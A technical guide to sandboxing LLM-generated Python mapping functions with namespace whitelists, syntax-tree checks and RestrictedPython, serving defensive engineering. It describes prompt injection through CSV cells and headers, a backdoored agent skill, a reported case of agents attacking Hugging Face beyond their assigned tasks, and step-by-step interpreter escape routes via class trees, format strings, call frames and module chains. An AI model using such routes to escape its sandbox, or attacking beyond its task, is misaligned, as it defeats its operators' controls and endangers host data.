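# Running Model-Generated Mapping Functions in a Restricted Interpreter

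## Generated mapping functions and what can go wrong when they run

A mapping function takes one piece of data, such as a record, a table row or a grid, and returns it in another form. Programmers have long written these functions by hand to clean data or convert it between formats, but now they often have a large language model (LLM) write them. A program gives the model some sample records and a description of the desired output, gets back a few lines of Python, and runs them on the whole dataset, usually without anyone reading them first. The host is the program that calls the generated code, together with the machine it runs on. It holds files, passwords and network connections unrelated to the data. A sandbox is any arrangement meant to keep the generated code away from them.

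Suppose a shop receives a price list of 100,000 rows, put together from several suppliers. A row looks like `{'sku': 'A-17', 'price': '12,50 EUR', 'qty': '3'}`, where the SKU is the code for a product and every value is a string. The shop's database needs `{'sku': 'A17', 'unit_cents': 1250, 'quantity': 3}`. A model might write this:

```python
def map_row(row):
    amount = row['price'].replace(' EUR', '').replace(',', '.')
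    return {
        'sku': row['sku'].replace('-', ''),
        'unit_cents': round(float(amount) * 100),
        'quantity': int(row['qty']),
    }
```

The function only needs to read one dictionary, call a string method, and use the built-ins `round`, `float` and `int`. By default, Python gives it access to much more, and most of the security problems come from that extra access.

### Where models write such functions

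In data cleaning, the main attraction of generated functions is their low cost. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TabClean*, had models write a cleaning program from 150 labelled rows of a tax table, then ran it over all 200,000 rows with no further model calls. The model calls cost $0.08. IterClean, a system that repeatedly prompts a model to detect, verify and repair values, cost $93.49 on the same table. The gap depends on how regular the errors are. On a small table of bibliographic records, TabClean cost about twice as much as IterClean, and on a hospital table it repaired fewer of the errors. It also needs an hour or two of human labelling per table, while IterClean needs a few minutes. For large tables with recurring faults, though, the savings are a strong argument for generated programs. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) likewise recommends reusable generated functions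 for large datasets because their execution cost is fixed.

`map_row` does schema conversion, which fits records to the columns and types that another system expects. The survey *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025) describes DataMorpher, a system that executes conversion code generated by a model. Earlier methods had the model produce the converted records directly. The pipeline in *QUIETT* (2026) uses no target schema. It calls a model three times per table, to list problems, write a plan and write the code, and then reuses the cleaned table for every later question about it.

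Researchers use generated mapping functions to solve grid puzzles. In the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The models in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) answer with a Python function, `transform(grid)`. One failed attempt in the paper is a lookup table that repeats the same triple of numbers dozens of times, an example of the output a runner has to handle. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the model instead picks operations and arguments for a purpose-built machine, so its programs can only use what that machine offers.

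Agents, programs in which a model chooses actions in a loop, also run generated code. Ordinarily the model makes a tool call by naming one function and filling in its arguments. The host runs the function and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The model can instead write a script, which can call several tools and reshape the output of each for the next, and that reshaping is mapping. The 2024 paper *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* studied this approach under the name CodeAct. Pydantic, the company that develops the Monty interpreter for such scripts, tested both approaches on a request to compare the weather in London and Paris. Tool calls took four rounds with the model and 12.2 seconds, while a script took two rounds and 9.1 seconds. Pydantic calls the saving modest and expects larger savings on complicated tasks.

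### How Python finds a name, and what `exec()` does

When `map_row` runs, Python looks up each name among the function's local names first (`row` and `amount`), then in any enclosing function, then in the global namespace, and finally among the built-ins, such as `len`, `open` and `eval`, which Python supplies to all code. According to the Python documentation's *Execution model*, Python resolves names from outside the function when the function is called, and it finds the built-ins through the `__builtins__` entry in the global namespace. This matters for a sandbox because whoever controls the globals dictionary also controls what `round`, `float` and `int` mean inside `map_row`.

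The built-in function `exec()` takes program text and runs it. With the model's answer in the variable `source`, a minimal runner is three lines long:

```python
names = {}
exec(source, names)
map_row = names['map_row']
```

`exec()` always returns `None`, so the runner fetches the function from the dictionary afterwards. The same dictionary remains the function's global namespace through all 100,000 calls.

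If a runner passes `exec()` an empty dictionary as its globals, the generated code can still open files and import any installed module. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in functions*, `exec()` inserts a reference to the full set of built-ins when the dictionary has no `__builtins__` entry. If the runner passes no dictionary, the code runs in the caller's own scope and can also access the host program's variables by name, such as an open database connection.

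A partial repair is to fill `__builtins__` with only `round`, `float` and `int`. `map_row` still works, and a plain call to `open` raises a `NameError`. This is the idea behind permitted globals, a whitelist of the names that generated code may look up. But the Python documentation warns that overriding `__builtins__` "is not a security mechanism", since the code can still reach all the built-ins by other routes.

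The runner can also cause a failure unrelated to security if it passes separate dictionaries for globals and locals. Python then executes the text as though it were inside a class definition, so a helper function that the model defined next to `map_row` is stored in the locals. When `map_row` calls the helper, Python looks for it in the globals, and the run fails even though the code is correct. Using a single dictionary for both avoids this.

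Plain `exec()` exposes more than names. It runs the code inside the host process, and operating systems grant rights to processes, not to individual functions. `map_row` therefore runs under the host's user account and in its memory, with its network access and its environment variables, where servers commonly keep passwords and API keys. Once the code gets hold of `open`, it can read every file the host can read.

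### Four sources of harm

The most ordinary source of harm is an unintentional mistake by the model. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the security guide for the smolagents agent library, rates this risk as low but mentions cases in which a model tried to run potentially dangerous code while attempting to help. In *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis*, Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) worried that code generated for their agent, Talk2Data, could accidentally overwrite files, exhaust memory or leak private data. Simple code can cause such problems. A loop that runs until it finds a comma will never finish on a price without one, and a list outside the function that grows with every call will eventually fill the memory.

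The version of `map_row` above misreads some European prices. In much of Europe "1.250 EUR" means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, but the function returns 125 cents for that string. A sandbox would not catch this error. Wang and colleagues argue that plausible code is not enough for reliable repair, and their system compares each candidate program's output with labelled rows before accepting it. That check would catch the price error only if the labelled rows included such a price.

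In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the data a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The model has to see sample rows to write `map_row`, and people outside the shop wrote those rows. Al Awad and colleagues put column names, value ranges and a few rows into the prompt. The *QUIETT* pipeline includes up to the first 50 rows and does not shorten long cells. In a pipeline built like that, a supplier who controls one early cell can fill it with a whole paragraph of instructions to the model, and the resulting code also runs on every other supplier's rows.

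Even the header line of a CSV file can carry a prompt injection. Flowise, a tool for assembling LLM applications, has a CSV Agent that answers questions about a spreadsheet. According to a GitLab advisory, the agent's prompt contains the file's column names and the user's question. The prompt also tells the model not to use `import`, `exec`, `eval` or `open`, but the model may follow hostile text in the same prompt instead. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in this agent that let attackers without an account run their own code with the rights of the service account. Flowise has since issued an update. Langflow, a similar tool, had a related problem in its own CSV Agent, which does the same job. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), named for the public identifier of the disclosed vulnerability, reports that the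 agent always switched on a setting that allows dangerous code, so an injected prompt could run commands on the server.

A tampered model or dependency can cause harm even when the sample rows are clean. *BadSkill* (2026) gives an example of a skill, a package that an agent loads for one kind of task, that contains a backdoored model. The skill rewrites CSV files with the delimiter, quote character and header setting the user requests. The harmless and triggering requests are nearly the same, except that the first specifies commas and the second specifies the pipe character. A tester who tried only commas could easily miss the backdoor. Researchers built this example, so it is evidence that the attack can work, but not that it is common. Hugging Face considers the risk from a compromised model extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure. Ordinary Python packages deserve the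 same suspicion, since anyone who alters a package that `map_row` may call also alters what `map_row` does.

Finally, a model may try to gain access it was not given. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that was outside the tasks OpenAI had set them. A model that converts prices has far less occasion to do this. But the shop may well use a general-purpose model, and its runner should not rely on a guess about how that model will behave.

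### What there is to protect

A runner's designer needs to know what the host holds before choosing a boundary. For the price list it comes to this:

| At stake | In the price-list job | What bad code could do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The list itself and everything else the service account can open | Read, overwrite or delete them |
| Secrets | The database password, the API key for the model | Copy them into a log or an output column |
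| Network | Internal services that trust the host | Call those services, or send data out |
| Other customers' rows | Another shop's list in the same process | Read or change it |
| Availability | Processor time, memory, disk space | Stall every job on the machine |
| Correct output | 100,000 prices and quantities | Return wrong values in the right format |

Cutting off the network protects neither availability nor correct output. A time limit does nothing for secrets, which take milliseconds to copy.

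### Two kinds of boundary

In a language-level sandbox, the interpreter itself enforces the restrictions. The sandbox may filter the names and operations available to ordinary Python code, or it may be a separate interpreter that lacks the dangerous operations. Either way, the generated code usually shares a process with the host, so code that escapes the sandbox can access whatever the host can. OS-level isolation runs the code in its own process, container or virtual machine, and the operating system or hardware blocks access regardless of what happens inside Python. Code that breaks out of the interpreter is still confined, but startup is slower and there is more machinery to maintain.

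How strongly a runner must isolate generated code depends on which source of harm its builder wants to guard against. A short list of names stops most accidental file access, because a model that calls `open` by mistake gets an error and will rarely stumble on a way around it. But hostile text in a sample row can steer the model towards one. Tool maintainers disagree on whether a restricted interpreter is enough. Hugging Face ships one that runs locally, but concedes that it is not fully secure and holds that the only secure way to run generated code is to isolate it from the local environment. Pydantic, which promotes its own interpreter, Monty, replies that many uses do not need a full sandbox if the interpreter starts with no access and the host adds functions one at a time. It also admits that "real hardness comes with time and stress", and Monty has so far had little of either.

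## Writing the list of permitted names

Restricting generated code to a list of permitted names takes five steps. The runner's developer lists the names the function needs, creates a globals dictionary with an explicit `__builtins__` entry, adds only the chosen names, parses the source to reject forbidden syntax, and only then runs the code. The first three steps control what a plain name such as `open` refers to. The fourth is necessary because Python code can also reach objects through attributes, which a list of names does not cover.

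### What `map_row` needs

The list has to be based on the job, not on the generated code. If a runner permitted every name in the model's answer, hostile code could gain access to `open` just by mentioning it. For the price list, the builder can decide in advance which names any reasonable answer would use. A few answers that someone has read and approved make a good starting point. RestrictedPython's *Usage in frameworks and Zope* describes `compile_restricted_exec`, which returns the names a piece of source uses, so the builder doesn't have to collect them by hand.

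| Name | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `round`, `float`, `int` | Permit | They convert text and numbers and touch nothing else |
| `.replace` on a string | Permit | It returns a new string and leaves the old one unchanged |
| `open` | Refuse | It reads and writes any file the host's account can open |
| `__import__` | Refuse | Every `import` statement calls it, including those that load modules for starting programs or using the network |
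| `eval`, `exec`, `compile` | Refuse | They turn text into code after the syntax check has finished |
| `getattr`, `setattr`, `delattr` | Refuse | The code can assemble the attribute's name while it runs, so a check of the source would miss it |
| `globals`, `locals`, `vars` | Refuse | They return whole namespaces |
| `type`, `object`, `super` | Refuse | They lead to classes, and from there towards the interpreter's internals |
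| `input`, `breakpoint` | Refuse | They wait for someone at a keyboard, so the job stalls |
| `print` | Refuse | It writes to the host's log, which could fill up or end up holding customer data |

Several of these exclusions are old. A copy of RestrictedPython's source kept by the Trinity Desktop project leaves out `open` because, according to its comments, it does direct input and output, and `vars` because it gives "uncontrolled namespace access". It also leaves out `type`, `object` and `super`, with a joking comment that the developers are too scared of Python's newer classes to support them.

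Including the permitted names in the prompt helps. Without them, a model will often begin its answer with `import re`, and the runner will reject a function that was otherwise fine.

### The `__builtins__` entry

When the `__builtins__` entry is missing, Python inserts the built-ins available to the code that calls `exec()`, which in a runner is the host program. Julien Palard confirmed this on the Python tracker (2016) from the source code of CPython, Python's standard implementation.

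What Python inserts is also the host's own dictionary and not a copy. In the same Python tracker discussion, Palard passed `exec()` an empty dictionary and ran one line that replaced `len` with a piece of text. Afterwards `len` was that piece of text in his own session too. Generated code run this way could change what `round` means for every other job in the process. The repair is to build a new dictionary each time:

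```python
BUILTINS = {'round': round, 'float': float, 'int': int}
names = {'__builtins__': dict(BUILTINS)}
```

The rule also affects any wrapper around `exec()` that the host offers to generated code. The wrapper runs with the host's built-ins, so if the code passes it an empty dictionary, Python adds the complete set to that dictionary. *Challenge* (Ribbens, 2016), a post to the Python developers' mailing list, asked readers to break a restricted mode that still permitted `exec`. One reader objected the same day that an empty dictionary would restore the built-ins, and Ribbens stopped the code from supplying its own namespaces.

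Replacing `__builtins__` used to have a larger effect. O'Reilly's *Restricted Execution* describes an early version of Python that treated code as restricted whenever its `__builtins__` was not the standard one, and hid some internals from that code. Python 3 has no such mode. Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, a guide to defensive coding, warns that the old `rexec` module, which was built on this mode, cannot safely contain untrusted code. The idea that a short `__builtins__` is a security boundary persisted after the mode was removed. Python's documentation has warned against this idea only since March 2026, when the maintainers accepted StanFromIreland's (2026) change, *Warn that overriding `__builtins__` for eval is not a security mechanism*. They accepted it on the grounds that the old wording suggested readers could ignore the warning about running arbitrary code.

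An explicit `__builtins__` handles ordinary mistakes well, such as trying to save a backup file before converting a price. On its own, it is weak against a prompt injection, a backdoored model or a model that tries to gain more access, because even the permitted `round` has a dunder attribute (one with double underscores on both sides of its name) that gives access to the full set of builtins.

### Checking the syntax tree

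Before Python runs source code, it parses the text into a syntax tree. An attribute such as `.replace` becomes an `Attribute` node, a lookup such as `row['price']` becomes a `Subscript` node, and so on. The standard `ast` module builds the tree without executing anything, so a runner can inspect every node first. `map_row` uses only 16 kinds of node:

```python
import ast

METHODS = {'replace'}
SYNTAX = (ast.Module, ast.FunctionDef, ast.arguments, ast.arg, ast.Assign,
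          ast.Return, ast.Name, ast.Load, ast.Store, ast.Call, ast.Attribute,
          ast.Subscript, ast.Constant, ast.Dict, ast.BinOp, ast.Mult)

def load(source):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if not isinstance(node, SYNTAX):
            raise ValueError(f'syntax not permitted: {type(node).__name__}')
        if isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id.startswith('_'):
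            raise ValueError(f'name not permitted: {node.id}')
        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and node.attr not in METHODS:
            raise ValueError(f'attribute not permitted: {node.attr}')
    names = {'__builtins__': dict(BUILTINS)}
    exec(compile(tree, '<model>', 'exec'), names)
    return names['map_row']
```

The check runs once per function, no matter how many rows the function processes. It has to come before `exec()`, because `exec()` immediately runs any statement outside the function.

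This list is too strict for most work. It excludes `if`, `for` and `.strip()`, which a model could reasonably use on a price. A practical list adds conditions, comparisons, loops and perhaps a dozen string methods. Most of these additions carry little risk, but `while` makes endless loops possible again. Even with the strict list, a function can use too much memory by multiplying a string by a billion. Ribbens conceded that his check could not prevent endless loops or memory exhaustion, so a runner needs separate limits for both.

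The string method `format` fills in a template, which can access attributes of the values inserted into it. Python parses the template only when the program runs, so a syntax check treats it as ordinary text. An f-string, such as `f'{amount} EUR'`, is parsed as part of the source, so any attribute access inside it appears in the syntax tree. A runner can therefore permit f-strings and refuse `format`.

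The syntax check mainly defends against hostile code from an injected instruction, a backdoored model or a model that tries to gain more access. Legitimate mapping functions almost never use dunder attributes, so banning these attributes rarely blocks a legitimate function. The check does not protect against a tampered package, because it covers only the model's source, not the code inside the functions that the source calls.

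When a function fails the check, the runner can send the error back to the model and request another attempt. Retrying recovers many harmless answers, but it also reveals to a hostile model what the runner blocks. A cap of two or three attempts keeps most of the benefit.

### Why a whitelist and not a blacklist

A blacklist starts from everything Python offers and removes what looks dangerous, so its author has to know about every dangerous name, including those added in future versions. Python 3.7, for example, added the built-in `breakpoint`, which starts a debugger. A runner that copied all the built-ins and deleted `open`, `eval` and `exec` would have gained `breakpoint` with the upgrade. With a whitelist, a new name stays unavailable until someone adds it. If the author forgets a name that a harmless function needs, the function fails and someone notices.

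In an experiment, Ribbens blocked all names and attributes that begin with an underscore, plus a few others that expose the state of a running generator. Python 3.5 had just introduced a similar attribute for coroutines, which are functions that can pause and resume. Ribbens had not used that version, so he left the attribute off his list. A reader used it to escape the sandbox on the first day, and Ribbens then added it. A short whitelist of string methods would have blocked the attribute even if nobody knew it existed.

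In the same discussion, Victor Stinner, who wrote an earlier project called pysandbox, recalled that he too had kept adding entries to a blacklist and that it had not worked. He also called any sandbox inside CPython "broken by design". That objection applies to whitelists as well, and the escapes in the next section give it considerable support. Still, a whitelist is clearly better to maintain than a blacklist.

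### Permitting one function instead of a module

Adding an object to the whitelist also gives the code access to whatever it can reach through that object's attributes. Suppose prices arrive in many formats, and the generated code uses `re.sub`, which replaces text by pattern. Permitting the module `re` gives the code every function in it. It also gives the code every module that `re` has imported, because Python stores those as ordinary attributes, and each of them leads to others in turn.

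Agenta, an open-source platform for building and evaluating LLM applications, had this problem. It let users write their own evaluation code and ran it under RestrictedPython, with the numerical package `numpy` on the list of safe modules. According to the CVE record *Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026), part of `numpy` exposed Python's `inspect` module, through which code could reach the table of all loaded modules and then a function that runs system commands. By permitting `numpy`, Agenta had unintentionally permitted system commands too, and any user with an account could take over the API server. Agenta first removed `numpy` from the list and, in later versions, stopped using RestrictedPython.

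The builder can avoid this by supplying a small object that holds only the chosen function:

```python
import re
from types import SimpleNamespace

names['re'] = SimpleNamespace(sub=re.sub)
```

Generated code can now call `re.sub(...)` as usual, provided that `sub` is also a permitted attribute. It cannot reach the rest of the module through ordinary attributes. However, the function's `__globals__` attribute still gives access to the module's globals, so this technique depends on the syntax check to block it.

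A short list of permitted names also helps against a tampered dependency, because a package has fewer chances to do damage through the generated code if that code can't call it. The list doesn't help if someone has altered a permitted function such as `re.sub`.

### Objects that the code can change

Some harmless-looking objects cause trouble because the host and the generated code share them. Suppose the runner supplies a dictionary of exchange rates, `RATES`, and the model writes `RATES.pop(currency)` instead of `RATES[currency]`. The first row in Swedish kronor converts correctly, but the call also removes the rate, so the next kronor row fails. If the same process handles other shops, their kronor conversions fail too. Hostile code could instead change a rate, which would make later conversions wrong without raising an error.

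Numbers, strings and tuples that hold only such values are safe to share because code cannot change them. Dictionaries, lists and most other objects need a copy for each job, or for each call if rows must not affect one another. The row also needs a copy. `map_row(dict(row))` is enough for the price list, where every value is a string, but a row that contains lists needs a deep copy.

Modules are shared objects as well. Ribbens considered imports fundamentally unsafe because the code might alter a module that the host would then keep using. His program copied selected contents of a module into a new object. The `SimpleNamespace` above does the same on a small scale. If the generated code reassigns `re.sub`, it changes only the stand-in and not the host's `re` module.

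Copies mostly guard against the model's mistakes, but they also stop one customer's hostile function from planting data in another's job. They don't help once code has escaped the interpreter, because it can then find the originals.

### How RestrictedPython rewrites the code

The syntax check above compares names but can't determine the types of the objects they are used on. For example, `.replace` on a string returns a new string, but `.replace` on a `Path`, Python's object for a file location, renames a file on disk, and the two look the same in the source. RestrictedPython handles this by rewriting the code so that a function chosen by the host checks each access while the program runs.

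The package comes from Zope, a web application server whose users could write small scripts in the browser, and has been released separately since 2007. Plone, a content management system built on Zope, uses it, and the test examples in Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* import a security manager along with the guards. People who write such scripts typically have accounts on the site, so their scripts are a milder threat than text from an unknown supplier.

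The host calls `compile_restricted` in place of Python's `compile`, which parses the source and visits every node of the tree. RestrictedPython's *API overview* explains that each permitted kind of node has its own method and that the compiler refuses any node without one. New Python syntax therefore stays blocked until the maintainers add a method for it, which they sometimes delay deliberately. According to the changelog on the project's page in Python's package index, *RestrictedPython* (PyPI, 2026), they permitted the harmless-looking `...` statement in May 2019, withdrew it four months later because its security implications were not entirely clear, and permitted it again in May 2026.

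The compiler also rejects names that begin with an underscore. The project's tests, as published by Debian, show the message that RestrictedPython returns for an attribute called `_some_attr`: it is invalid because it "starts with" an underscore, with the line number in front. Everything that passes is then rewritten. This line from a mapping function

```python
amount = row['price'].replace(' EUR', '')
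```

becomes, in effect,

```python
amount = _getattr_(_getitem_(row, 'price'), 'replace')(' EUR', '')
```

`_getitem_` and `_getattr_` are guards, functions that the host places in the globals dictionary. Each receives the actual object and the name or index being looked up, then returns the value or raises an exception. Generated code cannot replace the guards with its own versions because it may not use names that begin with an underscore. Version 8.3 fixed a defect in that rule.

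RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* says that the package "only provides the raw material for restricted execution", and the host has to supply the rest. What it must supply depends on what the generated code does, as that page and RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* set out:

| In the source | What happens after rewriting | What the host supplies |
|---|---|---|
| `a.b` | The code calls `_getattr_(a, 'b')` | `_getattr_` |
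| `a[0]` | The code calls `_getitem_(a, 0)` | `_getitem_` |
| `a.b = c` or `del a.b` | The code first calls `_write_(a)` | `_write_` |
| `for x in a` | The loop runs over `_getiter_(a)` | `_getiter_` |
| `for x, y in a` | A guard also checks the unpacking | `_iter_unpack_sequence_` |
| `print(x)` | The text goes to a collector | `_print_` |
| `class A:` | Python creates the class with the given metaclass | `__metaclass__`, `__name__` |
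| `import m` | Python calls the import hook as usual | `__import__`, if the host permits imports |

If the host leaves out a guard, the code fails with a `NameError` when it reaches a line that needs it. The failure doesn't leak anything, but a loop in a rarely used branch could stop the job at row 70,000, so it is better to supply the common guards from the start.

`map_row` needs only two of them, since it has no loops and builds its result in one expression. RestrictedPython includes a ready-made attribute guard, `safer_getattr`, which blocks names with a leading underscore and the `format` method of strings. For a narrow job, the host can be much stricter:

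```python
from operator import getitem
from RestrictedPython import compile_restricted

def read_attribute(obj, name):
    if type(obj) is str and name in {'replace', 'strip'}:
        return getattr(obj, name)
    raise AttributeError(f'{name} is not permitted')

names = {
    '__builtins__': dict(BUILTINS),
    '_getattr_': read_attribute,
    '_getitem_': getitem,
}
exec(compile_restricted(source, '<model>', 'exec'), names)
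map_row = names['map_row']
```

This guard permits `.replace` only on strings, not on other objects such as a `Path`. An item guard could similarly limit the code to the columns `sku`, `price` and `qty`, so that a function for suppliers' prices never reads the shop's profit margins. Guarding adds six function calls per row, or 600,000 for the whole list, which take little time compared with most jobs' reading and writing.

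### Where the guards stop

A runner copied from the shortest example in the RestrictedPython documentation is not restricted. That example compiles the source restrictively but calls `exec()` without a dictionary, and according to the documentation, such code can still use the full set of library modules. Another example, in the section on printing, sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr`, which keeps the demonstration short but removes the check on `format`.

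The package also has three ready-made sets of built-ins. `safe_builtins` holds basic functions and exceptions, `limited_builtins` adds restricted versions of `range`, `list` and `tuple`, and `utility_builtins` gives access to modules such as `math`, `random` and `string`. They are convenient for a general scripting service, but `map_row` needs only three names, and a dictionary with three entries is easier to review. The shortcut `safe_globals` is a single shared dictionary, so if a runner passes it to `exec()` as the only namespace, each generated function stays in it and the next job can call it.

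The write guard, `_write_`, applies only when code assigns to or deletes part of an object. The package's own version, `full_write_guard`, makes the attributes of most objects read-only but lets code change dictionaries and lists. A method call such as `RATES.pop(currency)` bypasses the guard because the compiler treats it as an attribute read followed by a call. So even with RestrictedPython, the host should copy `RATES`.

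The guards also don't apply inside the functions that restricted code calls. django-moo, a server for text-based games whose players write small programs called verbs, used RestrictedPython with the standard `string` module on its permitted list. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* explains that a formatting class in that module calls Python's real `getattr` instead of the guarded one, so a verb could use it to read forbidden attributes and reach the game's database layer. The developers removed `string` from the list. They also install two attribute guards, one for dotted reads such as `obj.name` and one that replaces the built-in `getattr`, because the first doesn't cover calls to `getattr`. According to GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a list of the package's known vulnerabilities, version 8.4 fixed the `string` vulnerability in September 2026, so a runner should use version 8.4 or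 later.

The maintainers state on PyPI that RestrictedPython "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", although it helps to define a trusted environment in which to execute untrusted code. They support only CPython, and they released the preliminary version for Python 3.15 with a warning that nobody had yet done a security audit. For the price list, RestrictedPython with a strict guard is a clear improvement on a syntax check alone. It prevents more mistakes and puts more obstacles in the way of injected code, a backdoored model or a model that tries to gain more access. It does not restrict a tampered package, because the package's code never passes through the restricted compiler.

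### safepyrun and the clumsy model

safepyrun gives up the attempt to stop a determined attacker and says so. Howard (2026), in *safepyrun*, describes the package as a way for a language model to run code "safely(ish)" in a user's real Python session, with the user's own data and libraries. It assumes a well-meaning model that is sometimes clumsy, for example one that invents a cleanup step and deletes a directory.

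An earlier version of safepyrun worked much as RestrictedPython does. Its documentation page, *safepython*, describes a component that rewrites the syntax tree, a hook for attribute access and a list of functions the code may call. Version 0.2.11, released in November 2026, permits most computation and restricts side effects instead. CPython raises an audit event, an internal notification, when a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network. safepyrun uses these events to block network access, starting other programs and writing outside approved directories. A short syntax check also rejects `exec`, `eval`, `compile` and imports of modules such as `socket`.

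The user can make exceptions by passing a function to `allow()`, which marks it as trusted. While that function runs, safepyrun permits operations it would otherwise block. In one of Howard's examples, a function that starts another program fails until the user registers it. By default, the code may write to the current directory and `/tmp`. The user can choose other directories or attach a rule to a particular method, such as one that permits only `.csv` and `.json` files.

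This design suits exploratory work, where nobody can list the necessary names in advance. It also catches a harmful write deep inside a library, which RestrictedPython would miss, so it may limit some of the damage from a tampered package. It is an awkward fit for `map_row`. The current version doesn't allow `def`, so the model would have to write a loop or a list expression over all the rows. New variables also go back into the caller's session by default, so a careless assignment to `rows` could replace the host's variable of that name.

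The more serious limitation for the price list is that safepyrun does not restrict file reads. One of Howard's examples reads `/etc/passwd`, the file of user accounts on a Unix system, to show that the write restrictions do not affect reading. An instruction hidden in a supplier's row could make the model write code that copies a password file into the `sku` column, and safepyrun would not block it. An analyst with trusted data may find that acceptable, but a shop that accepts files from outside should not.

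## How code escapes from a restricted interpreter

Removing a name such as `open` from the built-ins doesn't remove the function. The host still uses it to read the price list, so it stays in the memory of the same process that runs `map_row`. Python supports introspection, which lets a running program examine its own objects, classes and function calls. Generated code can use introspection to follow references from a harmless value to a function that the runner withheld.

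### From a string to `open`

Suppose the code has no built-ins at all and holds only the string `'12,50 EUR'`. In CPython, five steps lead from there to `open`:

1. Every object refers to its class, so the string leads to `str`.
2. Every class refers to the class it inherits from, and the chain always ends at `object`.
3. Every class can list the classes that inherit directly from it. For `object`, that list covers the whole process, including classes from modules that the host imported for its own use.
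4. Some of those classes have methods written in Python. Such a method is a function, and a function refers to the global namespace of the module that defined it, because it looks up names there whenever it runs.
5. That namespace has a `__builtins__` entry with the full set of built-ins, including `open` and `__import__`.

The runner's short `__builtins__` dictionary doesn't stop the escape, because the code never looks up a name that is missing from it. Permitted functions can shorten the escape. Code that uses `re.sub` can start at step 4, and `round` gives direct access to the built-ins.

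Every step uses a dunder attribute, so a syntax check that refuses those attributes blocks this path. Most published escapes reach the same objects by a path that the check misses. RestrictedPython has had several such gaps. GCVE lists six advisories for it since 2023:

| Advisory | Route | Versions with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | Call frames reached through generators | 5.3 and 6.1 |
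| CVE-2023-41039 | Format strings | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | An exception that holds a protected object | 7.3 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | A memory-safety bug in CPython | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | A parameter that replaces a guard | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | The `string.Formatter` class | 8.4 |

### Attribute names missing from the source

A syntax check misses attribute names that the code builds at runtime, so the list for `map_row` leaves out `getattr`. A guarded replacement for `getattr` can also be flawed. According to the changelog on PyPI, RestrictedPython 7.2 fixed a potential breakout in the package's own `safer_getattr` in August 2024.

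The string method `format` has the same effect, and its templates can follow a chain of attributes. NVD's *CVE-2023-41039 Detail* explains that whoever controls the template can read everything reachable through those attributes. Ribbens, whose 2016 experiment allowed `format`, had considered this and correctly argued that a text description of an object is not the object. But the description can still reveal a secret. If a module keeps the database password in a global variable, a template can copy the password into the `sku` column.

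`string.Formatter`, the class behind the django-moo flaw, is more dangerous because some of its methods return the object itself, and code can reach the built-ins from there. The 2023 advisory named this class, but according to GCVE, hosts that supplied the standard `string` module themselves remained exposed until version 8.4, three years later. In between, the maintainers closed a related leak through exceptions. When an attribute lookup fails, the `AttributeError` holds the object on which it failed. If trusted code does the lookup on a protected object, restricted code can catch the error and get the object from it.

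f-strings, which a syntax check can inspect, are riskier in an evaluator that does the formatting itself. asteval is a Python package that works through the syntax tree node by node instead of calling `exec()`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) traces a full escape to the way asteval handled values inserted into f-strings. A crafted format string could run any Python code with the application's rights.

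### Call frames

While a function runs, Python keeps a record of the call, known as a frame. The frame holds the function's local variables, refers to its globals and built-ins, and links to the caller's frame. The host calls `map_row`, so code in `map_row` that obtains its own frame can follow that link to the frame of the host function and read the local variables there, such as an open database connection.

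Generators and coroutines expose their frames through ordinary attributes, and an exception's traceback refers to the frames the exception passed through. These attributes have names beginning with `gi_`, `cr_`, `tb_` or `f_`, so a rule against leading underscores misses them. healeycodes' *Running Untrusted Python Code* reproduces an example in which code without any built-ins finds an exception class through the class tree under `object`, catches an exception, and recovers the built-ins from a frame.

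The coroutine escape in Ribbens's challenge started at the coroutine's frame and followed its callers up to a frame with ordinary built-ins. When Ribbens added the attribute `cr_frame` to his blacklist, he typed `cb_frame`. A misspelled blacklist entry blocks nothing and raises no error, and three days passed before Victor Stinner pointed this one out. By then Ribbens had also blocked the link from a frame to its caller, so the mistake probably did no harm.

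Seven years later, RestrictedPython was found to have the same weakness. According to OSV's *GHSA-wqc8-x2pr-7jqh* (2023), the package allowed generators but did not check access to frames. The fix forbids the relevant attributes by name. GitLab adds that Zope and Plone sites were at risk only if their administrators let untrusted users edit scripts, which it considers extremely rare. A system that runs model-written functions, however, normally runs code from untrusted authors.

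### Modules that lead to other modules

Agenta gave its users access to system commands by permitting `numpy`. The vm2 package, which runs untrusted JavaScript inside Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript on servers, had similar flaws. It lets the host choose which of Node's built-in modules the code may load, and it always blocks some dangerous ones. In May 2026 the vm2 maintainers disclosed that this blacklist lacked `process`. That module has a function that returns any other built-in module, including the one for starting programs, even if the host has excluded it. The blacklist also contained `inspector` but not `inspector/promises`, which has the same powers.

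The maintainers gave this flaw, CVE-2026-47140, the highest possible severity score, 10.0. It affected only hosts that had permitted one of the two modules or used a wildcard to permit nearly everything, so the default settings were safe. On the same day, the maintainers disclosed that a host could exclude the network modules `http` and `net` but still leave available the internal modules they rely on.

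A module can also leak data without letting code escape the sandbox. CVE-2026-47141 concerns Node modules for monitoring a process. If the host permitted one called `diagnostics_channel`, sandboxed code could see the web requests the host was handling for other people, including their login tokens. Version 3.11.4 of vm2 fixed all three flaws.

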